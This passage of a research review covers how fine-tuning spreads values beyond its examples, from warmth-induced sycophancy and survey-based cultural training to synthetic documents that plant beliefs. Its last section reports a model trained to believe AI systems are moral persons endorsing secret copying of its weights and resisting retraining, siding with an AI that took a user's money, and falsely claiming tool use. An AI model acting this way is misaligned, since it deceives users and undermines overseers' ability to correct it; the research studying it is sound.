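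Some of the values that appeared alongside the intended one were closely related to it. Models trained towards honesty often expressed respect and transparency, those trained towards justice expressed fairness and equality, and those trained towards creativity expressed innovation. Some of these pairs are near-synonyms, so the labelling model may have given one trait two names. Empathy, understanding and respect were also common after almost any training, even training towards violence. Arora and colleagues mainly report the most frequent values for each model, so it is hard to tell which values became less frequent. They do show that some training failed. When they tried to induce deception in the post-trained models, the most frequent values were transparency and accountability.

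Fine-tuning alone also did very little in the post-trained models, raising the frequency of the intended value from about 3% to about 4%. The main results come from combining fine-tuning with a system prompt that asked for the value, which raised the frequency to between 22% and 56%. Much of the spread in the post-trained models may therefore come from the prompt. In the pretrained models, the prompt alone had almost no effect, so fine-tuning must have contributed more.

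To test safety, the researchers gave the models 500 harmful instructions. Refusals rose after training towards honesty, empathy, legality or privacy, and fell after training towards violence or deception. Training towards creativity reduced refusals the most. This may be because creative answers in the preference data usually do what the user asked, while refusals are rarely very creative.

Value induction also made the models sound more human. On a benchmark of 14 human-like behaviours, all 15 values increased empathetic language and validation (affirming the user's opinions and feelings). A Mistral model trained towards humour claimed to have a body. However, expressions of desire became less common. Arora and colleagues interpret the rise in validation as a rise in sycophancy, or flattering agreement. Since such different values had the same effect, the cause may be the shared conversations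 or the system prompt. Training on random pairs from the same collections would help separate these causes. Validation is milder than sycophancy in the usual sense, because a model can acknowledge someone's feelings without agreeing with a false claim.

### Warm models and false beliefs

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, directly tested whether models agree with false claims. They took 3,667 answers from real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer tone without changing their meaning or accuracy. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers.

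The training examples taught a change of style, but the models also became less accurate. Error rates on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them kindly, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

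Fine-tuning in general does not explain the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm answers were somewhat shorter than the originals, but errors still rose by 7 points after adjusting for length. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect, which again suggests that the models associated warmth with agreement before fine-tuning.

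Ibrahim and colleagues propose that this association comes from human writing, where people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting each other. It could also come from preference training, if human raters reward agreeable answers. Their experiments can't distinguish these sources, because all five models had already been post-trained as assistants.

The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for a drop in the smallest model's knowledge score, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. Arora and colleagues contrast these results with their own, in which value induction barely affected scores on standard tests, but the two studies agree more than they suggest.

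Tone had a similar effect in one of Graham and colleagues' experiments. They trained GPT-4.1 on accurate food safety advice written in the voice of a wellness magazine. When users described dangerous delusions or harmful plans, the model's average score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Training on the same subject in a scientific voice instead raised the score to 0.82.

### Schwartz's circle or patterns in text

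So far, the spread could reflect a real structure in human values, or just the tendency of certain opinions and styles to appear together in text. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed such a structure, arranging basic human values in a circle with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Benevolence (care for the people close to us) is near universalism (concern for everyone), while self-direction is opposite conformity. The circle describes a tendency, and *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) notes that real texts can express opposing values together.

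Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, turned the circle into a prediction about activations. They used a version with 20 evenly spaced values, so each step is 18 degrees. If a model represents values in this way, the similarity between two values $k$ steps apart should be

$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k)$$

The predicted similarity is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The researchers then found a direction for each value in Qwen3.5-9B by comparing its activations on answers that expressed the value with those on neutral answers. The similarities between these directions had a rank correlation with the predicted ones of up to 0.51, or up to 0.33 after instruction tuning. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, also found that value directions in other models partly reproduce Schwartz's relations.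 Language models therefore seem to learn something like Schwartz's circle, though the match is moderate and post-training may weaken it.

Training doesn't necessarily follow the circle, even when a model has it. When Abootorabi and colleagues added a direction found by comparing activations, the model favoured neighbouring values more and opposing values less. They also tried methods that learn a direction by rewarding the desired answers. These changed the intended value about as well, but their effects on other values were almost unrelated to the circle. These methods resemble fine-tuning more than comparing activations does, since one of them uses a loss similar to DPO's. The analogy is loose, because fine-tuning changes many weights and these methods learn a single vector. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) found another departure from the circle. When models received instructions that combined opposing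 values, one often dominated. Conformity, for example, tended to suppress hedonism.

Some of the fine-tuning results fit both explanations. Creativity belongs with self-direction on the circle, opposite conformity, so the circle could predict that training towards creativity would reduce refusals. The make-up of the preference data would also predict this.

The warmth results fit Schwartz's circle poorly. His surveys treat honesty as part of benevolence, so a model that became kinder should, if anything, have become more willing to tell the truth. Instead, it agreed with false claims, which is easier to explain if warmth and agreement often occur together in text.

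Another of Graham and colleagues' results is even harder to explain by values. They asked the economics models about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The original GPT-4.1 chose right, clockwise or a similar option 47% of the time. This rose to 54% after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics answers and fell to 42% after fine-tuning on left-leaning ones. The right-leaning model even chose starboard over port more often, though its choices between east and west did not change. Low capital taxes and starboard are connected by the word "right" rather than by any value. This effect may be shallow, and answers to literal questions about left and right hardly changed in Gemma 3.

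On balance, associations in text explain more of these results than the circle does. The two explanations overlap, because Schwartz based his circle on people's survey answers and the same people write the text that models learn from. *Beyond Independent Labels* compares the true circle with one whose values are in random order, a control that could help separate the two explanations. If the random circle predicted the spread after fine-tuning as well as the true one, Schwartz's order would not explain the spread.

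### When opinions ought to move together

Related values should arguably move together. If a person came to care more about honesty but became no more transparent, we would doubt their sincerity. An economist who thinks regulation usually fails has some reason to doubt environmental regulation too. If fine-tuning never affected anything beyond its examples, developers would have to teach every case separately.

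This is right, so breadth alone doesn't show over-extension. A new answer is over-extension when the lesson gives no reason for it. An argument about taxes on capital can support a view about carbon taxes, but it gives no reason to accept race science or to turn right at a fork. A preference for country music gives even less support for other views. By this standard, the move from honesty to transparency is sound generalisation, while the music model's hard-right answers are over-extension. Many of the shifts on crime and the environment fall in between, partly because the judge's scores don't separate using economic reasoning from adopting a conservative outlook.

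A model that generalises well should also stop applying a lesson when a stronger reason overrides it. Sympathy is a good reason to correct a sad person gently, but not to tell them that the Earth is flat. The warm models failed here even though every training example was supposed to keep the original facts. The examples didn't make clear that warmth should give way to accuracy, because few if any brought the two into conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding examples of warm but honest disagreement, of the kind a skilled therapist might give. These would show the model directly where warmth should give way.

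The most informative political questions are those where a principle implies one answer and most of its supporters give another. Someone who distrusts government intervention in markets has a reason to favour looser drug laws, but many American conservatives who share that distrust favour strict ones. If training on right-leaning economics answers taught GPT-4.1 the principle, its answers about drugs should move towards looser laws, whereas if the training mainly made it write like a typical conservative, they should move towards stricter ones.

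## Survey answers from other cultures

The economics and music answers expressed outlooks that GPT-4.1 could already recognise. Surveys from other countries are a more direct test of unfamiliar norms, because they record what people think in places that English text may describe poorly. The World Values Survey asks people around the world the same questions about religion, family, politics and morals. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that the survey's seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covered 93,728 people in 64 countries. One question asks how important God is in your life, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). In China 52% of people answered 1, while in the United States 39% answered 10.

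### From an interview to a training example

*Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) was an early attempt to train a language model on these answers. It rewrote each answer as a sentence of the form "A person in [Country] believes [Topic] is [Moral rating]" and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the sentences. On pairs of country and topic left out of training, the correlation between the model's moral scores and national averages rose from 0.27 to 0.83. Its correlation with a set of English speakers' moral ratings fell from 0.80 to 0.71. Comparing the model's scores with national averages doesn't test whether it has learned how much people in a country disagree.

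In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) trained models to predict individual respondents' answers. Each prompt describes one respondent in about 60 words, such as a 68-year-old Roman Catholic man from Australia who respects tradition and generally trusts people. Given this description and a question, the model has to return the number that the person chose. In supervised fine-tuning, the person's own answer is the target. In DPO, that answer is the preferred one, and a different answer from another respondent is the rejected one. Ziaei trained the models on up to 100,000 answers from people in 12 countries to 15 questions, and tested them on 10,000 answers to six other questions.

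### Half the human spread

Accuracy here is the share of respondents whose exact number the model returns. To measure variety as well, Ziaei divides the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the human answers:

$$\sigma_r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

Ziaei calls this "dispersion retention", calculates it for each question in each country, and averages the results. Suppose four people answer 1, 5, 5 and 9.

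| Model's answers for the same four people | Accuracy | Dispersion retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 50% | 0 |
| 3, 5, 5, 7 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 5, 1, 9, 5 | 0% | 1 |

Accuracy can therefore hide a complete loss of variety, and a model can have perfect retention while getting every person wrong.

Ziaei followed one model through its whole training, from the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B to Tulu 3, a series of assistants built on it. The Western countries in the table are Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. The other seven are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

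| Stage | Accuracy | Retention, Western countries | Retention, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained version, fine-tuned on the survey | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Across all twelve countries, instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on general requests and answers) cut retention from 1.22 to 0.59. Survey fine-tuning with DPO produced the most accurate model in the study, but that model kept only half the human spread. It kept 11% for Nigeria, compared with 70% to 87% for the Western countries, yet it still got 60.9% of Nigerian answers right, compared with 53.1% of American ones.

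These accuracies are less impressive when compared with simple baselines. Always giving the most common answer to each question would score 52.6%, more than any model without survey training except GPT-4o, which scored 52.8%. Always giving each country's most common answer to each question would score 63.2%, with a retention of zero.

The fine-tuned model did learn something about which answers people give, even though its own answers became less varied. Ziaei also measured how far, on average, the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of human answers. Survey training reduced this distance from 0.69 to 0.55 points. The pretrained model had the smallest distance, 0.52, although its answers varied more than people's and it made larger errors about individuals. Some of the variety that instruction tuning removed was therefore probably noise.

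Ziaei's main tests took only the model's most probable answer, which could have hidden some variety. This is equivalent to a temperature setting of 0, while at 1 a model samples from its own probabilities. Raising the setting from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the fine-tuned Tulu model's answers and moved retention from 0.50 to 0.51, so the model had become almost certain of one answer for each description.

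### A stereotype or the most likely answer

Ziaei describes the result as a collapse towards one stereotype per group. Something similar would be expected under schema theory, since a schema keeps what is typical and leaves out most of the detail. But training a model to give the most likely answer could have the same effect without any stereotype.

Suppose that 60% of the people who fit a description answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. Supervised fine-tuning has its lowest loss when the model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, so in principle it preserves the disagreement. In DPO, six out of ten pairs mark "yes" as the better answer, and the loss is lowest when

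$$\frac{\pi(\text{yes})}{\pi(\text{no})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{yes})}{\pi_0(\text{no})}\times\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Ziaei set $\beta$ to 0.05, which makes the exponent 20 and multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 3,300. A model that started at even odds would then answer "yes" more than 99.9% of the time. One pass through the data may not move the model that far, but the formula explains the direction of the change and why a higher temperature did so little.

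A reinforcement learning experiment supports the same conclusion. Ziaei rewarded Qwen 3.5 9B for each answer according to how many people in a given country had chosen it. The model maximises this reward by always giving the most common answer, so the reward does not encourage variety. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, and retention fell from 0.73 to 0.21. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this kind of collapse arises naturally whenever training maximises expected reward.

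If the training method is responsible, supervised fine-tuning on individual answers should do better. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tried it on four models with 2 to 4 billion weights, using the World Values Survey and two American surveys. They compared how often two independent answers from a model would match with how often two people from the same demographic group agree. Before training, the typical rate for three of the models was 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. After about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human rate on all three surveys. One model's answers became less varied with very small training sets, then recovered with more examples. These results are medians over thousands of questions and groups, so a model could still do badly on a particular country.

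Ziaei's supervised model, a version of Qwen 3.5 9B, also lost little of its spread, with retention falling from 0.73 to 0.68. Instruction tuning is supervised too, but it halved the spread in Tulu. Its examples are not survey answers, so they don't train a model to reproduce human disagreement. The stage where variety disappears also differs between models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two models that went through the same three stages. One lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, and the other in DPO.

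The gap between countries is better evidence for stereotypes. Ziaei estimates that a model giving the average answer for each description would have a retention of about 0.31, because its answers would vary only between descriptions. The fine-tuned Tulu model's retention is well above this for Western countries but below it for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya. Ziaei concludes that the model's answers don't reflect differences among Nigerians that the descriptions convey.

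That conclusion may be too strong, because a model trained to give the most likely answer doesn't give averages. If 80% of devout Nigerians and 60% of less devout ones answer "1", the two groups have different averages but the same most common answer. Retention could therefore fall below Ziaei's estimate where opinion is lopsided, even without any stereotype. A fairer test would compare the model's answers with the most common answer for each description.

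One of the test questions asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The fine-tuned Tulu model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in the eleven countries where the question was asked, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. GPT-4o did the same without any survey training. This is the most common answer overall and also the most respectable one, whereas stereotypes of each country would produce answers that vary by country.

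The gap between countries almost disappears in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen models. It was at most 0.08 before survey training and after DPO, and zero after supervised fine-tuning. DPO therefore does not create a large gap by itself, and the gap must also depend on the original model. Ziaei suggests that countries like Nigeria appear less often in pretraining data, but does not measure this.

On balance, training the model to give the most likely answer explains most of the narrowing. A sparse schema of Nigeria might explain why Tulu's answers for that country lost more variety. But assimilation would make the model's errors lean towards an older idea of Nigerians, as the errors of Bartlett's readers leaned towards English life. Ziaei's results don't show that pattern.

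Some training sets leave out disagreement among respondents by including only the most common answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned Bielik, a Polish model, on the most common answers of the five demographic groups it had matched worst, all of them American. They left religious questions out of the training data, then tested the model on the importance of God. Its mismatch with the five groups fell by 16.8%, but the groups it matched worst were now elderly Chinese people instead of elderly Americans. They conclude that the training redistributed the bias without removing it.

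### Whether the other answers are still there

Ziaei tried to restore variety by sending a random 5% of the questions to the original Qwen 3.5 9B. Retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62 overall and from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria, while accuracy fell by about one point. But the added spread may not reflect real opinions. If a model always answers 1, replacing one answer in twenty with a 5 raises the standard deviation from 0 to 0.87. That is 44% of the real spread of Nigerian answers about wife-beating, even though the replacements use no information about Nigerians.

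Asking GPT-4o to estimate the whole distribution of answers, then sampling from that estimate, raised retention on the wife-beating question from 0 to 1.02. GPT-4o may therefore have stored more about the disagreement than its single answers showed. But the same method produced twice the real spread of opinion on whether family is important, a question on which nearly everyone agrees, so part of the improvement may come from a tendency to spread out every estimate.

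An experiment with more extreme training provides stronger evidence of hidden knowledge. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. They trained models to always choose the same side, then told them to answer from the other. The models did this easily at first but gradually lost the ability, even on topics left out of training. They usually also lost the ability to identify which answer matched the other view.

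Dierking and colleagues then briefly trained the affected Llama models to match answers to views. Both abilities rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept the side they had learned to prefer. This quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had blocked the other view without erasing it. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the wording, because the matching questions closely resemble the instructions to take a side.

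### Surveys and stories

A survey answer gives an attitude without any situation in which it matters. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested whether descriptions and stories would help. They trained a separate low-rank adapter for each of ten cultures, such as Korean and Turkish, using survey data that represents a culture's average opinion. Each adapter then judged whether texts from all ten cultures were offensive. If the Korean adapter has learned something specific to Korea, it should do better on Korean texts than the other nine. Their measure of distinctness is

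$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

where $n$ is the number of cultures and $M_{j,i}$ is the score of culture $j$'s adapter on texts from culture $i$. The result is 1 if every adapter is the best on its own culture. The stories came from NormAd, a collection of everyday scenes that illustrate a country's social norms.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
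|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and stories | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

With survey data alone, the Llama adapters had little tendency to do best on their own cultures. Adding stories improved distinctness in all three models, though only Llama's gain was large. The amount of text can't explain the gain, because it disappeared when Wikipedia text was also added. The smaller differences may not be meaningful, since ten adapters that had learned nothing about culture would also score close to 1 if they all performed about equally well.

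Stories may help because they show what a norm implies in a particular situation, while a number on a scale does not. For example, the survey measures how much people value their parents' approval but doesn't cover how to behave at a family dinner.

Survey training also changed scores on MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge. The pretrained Llama scored 35.1, and after survey training its adapters ranged from 19.7 for Turkish to 48.7 for Bengali. In the instruction-tuned version, the average fell from 45.4 to 42.8 after survey training, but rose to 50.4 with survey data and stories together. With stories alone it fell to 19.6, which Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute mainly to the model following instructions less well. The scores therefore depend on both knowledge and the ability to answer in the right format, so they are weak evidence that survey training damages factual knowledge.

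### A custom in the prompt against one in the weights

A model that has stored a norm accurately may still not use it, for example when a user or a web page describes a country's customs wrongly. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested this conflict between the prompt and what a model learned in training, using 9,261 scenarios about customs in 75 countries. In one, a host in Indonesia receives a wrapped present. The custom there is to open it later, but one version of the prompt says that people open gifts immediately.

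| Free answers that match the real custom | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country named | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and real custom stated | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false custom stated | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

When the prompt named no country, the models did much better on scenarios from English-speaking countries than on the rest. Naming the United States also changed their activations less than naming any other country, which suggests the United States was already their default.

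The false statements often changed the models' answers without erasing their knowledge. Arif and colleagues looked at scenarios that Llama had answered correctly when the prompt named only the country. With a false custom in the prompt, Llama still answered 25.5% of them correctly. That rose to 88.9% when the researchers stopped the model from attending to the false statement. In Gemma, it rose from 17.6% to 85.7%.

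Samiei and colleagues had suggested that a model may keep only the parts of a prompt that agree with its earlier knowledge. Here the models usually followed the prompt even when it contradicted that knowledge, but how often they did so depended on how the claim was presented. When the prompt attributed the false custom to a guide to local customs, no model gave the right answer more than 7.5% of the time. When the user expressed doubt about the custom, Llama answered correctly 43% of the time, Gemma 60% and Qwen 91%.

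Fine-tuning on correct answers for named countries improved the models' answers when the prompt named only the country, but made them more likely to go along with a false custom stated in the prompt. Llama's score rose from 58.6% to 70.4% on the first kind of prompt and fell from 17.3% to 5.7% on the second. The other two models changed in the same way. Arif and colleagues think this training taught the models to follow whatever the prompt states, though none of the training prompts stated a custom.

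Arif and colleagues then added training examples with values, true customs and false customs, in which the model corrects the false ones before answering. Scores on prompts with false customs rose to 85–92%, and were just as high for eight countries left out of training. They conclude that the models had learned a general way of handling stated customs, not facts about particular countries. The models also applied it slightly too broadly. When the prompt stated a true custom, they scored five to seven points lower than before any fine-tuning, and they became less willing to follow a genuine request from a person in the scenario.

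## A planted belief that AI systems are moral persons

Moral judgments depend on facts as well as values. Suppose someone thinks it is wrong to harm a person, and then learns that some AI systems are moral persons, meaning that they have interests others must respect. That person now has a reason to treat those systems differently, though none of their own values has changed. A model that learns such a fact should also change some of its judgments, if it connects the fact with its existing values.

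### Documents from an invented world

Synthetic document fine-tuning teaches a model a claim by training it on thousands of invented texts that treat the claim as true. Jose and Stastny used the method to present reward hacking as useful. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied how well it works with false claims, for example that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F.

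The method starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then lists kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, proposes specific examples, writes them and revises them. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Varying the documents hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model much better at using the claim in its reasoning. Attributing the claim to well-known people and institutions made no difference. A warning at the top of every document that its contents were false weakened the model's belief in only the most absurd claims. But when the training examples were chats with an instruction to pretend the claim was true, the model did not believe it afterwards. Inoculation prompting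 may work in a similar way, since in both cases the prompt gives the model a reason for its answer, and that reason no longer applies once the prompt is removed.

### How deep a belief goes

Slocum and colleagues test three aspects of what they call belief depth. The first is whether the model applies the claim in tasks that don't mention it. For the cake claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. The second is whether the belief survives a challenge, such as a debate with another model or a warning that the model has just been trained on something false. The third is whether the model's activations represent the claim the same way they represent its knowledge of true facts.

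In the tests of behaviour, another model judges whether each answer fits the planted claim or the original fact, and the score is

$$\text{belief rate} = \frac{n_{\text{planted}}}{n_{\text{planted}} + n_{\text{original}}}$$

The belief rate excludes unclear answers. If three answers out of ten fit the planted claim, one fits the original fact and six are unclear, the rate is 75%.

For the third aspect, Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that label a statement true or false from the model's activations. An ordinary probe, trained on general knowledge, labelled most planted claims as true. A stricter probe was also trained on examples of planted claims, both true and false.

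| Kind of false claim | Example | Belief when challenged | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly survived | Missed all of them |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly survived | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly survived | Detected them |
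| Absurd | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often weakened | Detected them |

The stricter probe may have partly detected the documents' style, since they use words like "surprising" more often than ordinary web pages do. But the model's behaviour supports the same conclusion. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find errors in a text. It had apparently kept the old law alongside the new one.

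The best predictor of success was the probability the model gave the false answer before training, which explained about 60% of the variation in most of the later scores. This fits the idea that a learner learns new material more easily when it agrees with what they already know. However, all the claims were about matters of fact, and Slocum and colleagues note that they did not test moral beliefs.

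### A report from 2027

In August 2026 one researcher used the method to plant a claim with moral consequences, as a short project for an AI safety programme. In the description, a group of university researchers called the "Machine Cognition Consortium" assesses fourteen advanced AI systems in 2027. These "long-horizon" systems work for long periods and keep their memories. Eleven of them meet all the core criteria for moral personhood, such as recognising past commitments as their own and forming their own goals. The consortium concludes that they are moral persons and that the people who deploy them have obligations to them.

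The researcher trained Qwen3-32B for three passes over 6,903 documents based on this description. Because the claim was about the future, the tests compared it with an invented opposite, in which the same consortium decided that such systems are not moral persons. Qwen scored highly on most of the behavioural tests, as if the claim were one of the more plausible kinds. Without this training, it also scored highly when the description was in its prompt.

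The questions in these tests often contained the term "long-horizon", and in ordinary conversation the fine-tuned model seemed to need such a cue to apply the planted belief. When a user asked whether it was fine to delete an annoying language model, the fine-tuned model said this was generally all right for a local copy. When the user added that the annoying model was a long-horizon agent, the fine-tuned model cited the 2027 assessment and reasoned that deletion might be like ending a person's life.

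The researcher then wrote a short dilemma about an AI system that has taken money from its user's bitcoin wallet. The system says it deserves the money because it has had to write degrading clickbait without pay. The models answered ten questions about this case, each in five versions. The original model almost never sided with the AI, while the fine-tuned model did so in 38% of its answers. When the original model had the description in its prompt, it sided with the AI much more often than the fine-tuned model did.

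### An interview and six jobs

A longer test used Petri, a tool in which one model plays out a scenario with the model under test and another model scores the conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 ran the conversations, which lasted up to 30 turns, and Claude Opus 5 scored them, mostly for bad behaviour such as deception. The fine-tuned model had five conversations in each of seven scenarios, but the original often had only four because some of its runs failed.

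The biggest change came in an interview about AI welfare. The fine-tuned model called itself a moral person, although the documents were about other systems. In one conversation it counted itself among the fourteen systems that the consortium had tested. It said it would be legitimate to secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion, and that it would resist retraining that removed this disposition. But it rejected disabling a shutdown mechanism, which it said would undermine the operator's control.

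Some of the rise in bad scores came from the test itself. Sonnet 5 had no information about the Machine Cognition Consortium and challenged the model about it, and Opus 5 marked the model down for inventing it. The model was repeating what it had learned in training, though under pressure it sometimes said it had made the consortium up, then insisted again that it existed. This problem doesn't affect the remarks about copying its weights, because those were about the model itself.

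In five workplace scenarios, the fine-tuned model behaved much like the original. These scenarios included deleting the memory of a long-running AI service, handling an AI's request for pay, and dividing a scarce resource between a human and an AI. In the other two, the model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent this, in one case by blackmail.

Five conversations per scenario is a small sample. If the planted belief caused bad behaviour in one conversation out of five, a scenario's five conversations would contain no example about a third of the time. At that rate in all five scenarios, however, the chance of finding no example in 25 conversations would be below 1%.

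In the remaining scenario, the model found evidence that other AI systems might be suffering harm. The fine-tuned model scored badly mainly because it claimed to have used tools it had not used, so the result reveals little about its view of AI welfare. Damage from the training could plausibly have caused these false reports. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, found that training a finished assistant on documents can make it end its answers with random text, which happened in 2% to 10% of one model's responses.

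Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a different kind of damage in Qwen3-8B, a smaller model related to the personhood model. Planting a single claim with synthetic documents barely changed Qwen3-8B's scores on three standard tests, but made it worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river.

### Too narrow and too broad

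The personhood model made two opposite errors. It often failed to use the claim when the usual cues were missing, and it applied the claim to itself, a case the documents did not cover.

Højmark and Scheurer, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call the first error a saliency problem. Their models could recall a planted fact when asked about it directly, but the fact did not affect the models' work on other tasks. In one of their examples, documents saying that European regulators prefer cautious programming might not affect how a model rewrites a program. Documents about what the regulators require when someone rewrites that kind of program work better.

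Slocum and colleagues had the opposite problem. Without ordinary web pages in the training data, their models brought up the planted fact in answers to distantly related questions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, also found that narrow training strongly biases a model's activations. The personhood model was trained without web pages too, but it mentioned the consortium less often than these results might suggest, possibly because it was trained on far fewer documents. Slocum and colleagues found that using fewer documents reduces these unprompted mentions.

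The workplace results are weaker evidence of the first error than they seem. The blackmail scenario used the current date, which is before the consortium's report, so the claim did not yet apply. Someone can also believe that an AI deserves pay and still refuse to make an unauthorised payment. A fine-tuned model that openly raised the AI's interests and then followed the rules would be applying the belief well, but scores for bad behaviour might not measure this. The clearest evidence for the first error is therefore a single example, the conversation about deletion.

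The second error is over-extension. The model attributed moral personhood to AI systems in general, including itself, instead of only to the eleven that had passed. The interviewer kept asking about the model's own interests, which made it easy for the model to apply the claim to itself. The model that learned to link joy with vermilion made a similar error when it used the colour for sand.

The desire to survive may have come from a concept the model already had. The description of the invented world mentions AI systems with their own goals but not copying weights, though some of the documents may have mentioned it. *Consciousness Cluster* (Chua et al., 2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 600 short examples in which it claimed to be conscious while still describing itself as an AI. Afterwards, the model expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to people monitoring its reasoning and said it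 wanted a lasting memory, none of which was in the training data. It remained helpful, and it acted on these preferences only when asked for its own contribution. Prompting the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had even stronger effects in the same direction, so the model probably associated consciousness with these attitudes before the training.

If Qwen has a similar concept of an AI that counts as a person, the documents may have activated it, and the concept may have supplied what they left out. This would be assimilation, like the English readers who added familiar details to the ghost story. Or the model may have imitated the systems in the documents without drawing any moral conclusion. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents which only discuss Claude's tendency to cheat can make a model cheat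 more or less often. Training Qwen on the opposite report, that the same systems are not persons, would help separate these explanations. If Qwen still defended its own survival, the finding about personhood would not be the cause.

Synthetic documents can also affect moral reasoning more broadly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used a small number of them to make a model more compassionate towards animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% after similar training on instructions and answers. It also showed more concern for humans. But those documents were about compassion, so the model did not have to work out the moral consequences of a factual report.

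### Why the prompt did more

The description affected answers to the bitcoin dilemma more when it was in the prompt than when it was in the training data. The researcher guesses that this is because most of the questions did not mention the date or the term "long-horizon", so the fine-tuned model had no cue to draw on the report, whereas the prompted model had the report in its context.

The prompted model may also have been going along with what it was told. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models given a false claim in the prompt used it in their reasoning about as readily as fine-tuned models, but often abandoned it when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger found that when Qwen3-8B accepted a false claim from its prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as the source. A long text about AI rights might also suggest to a model that the user wants a sympathetic answer. The longer test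 did not include the prompted model, so nobody knows whether its sympathy would have lasted.

But prompting also works better than fine-tuning on questions that a model can't answer just by agreeing with the prompt. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 invented but plausible news items, each with five questions about its consequences. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y)\cdot y$, and the model must work out that the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with at least 3 billion weights did well when the item was in the prompt, but poorly after fine-tuning on the item alone.

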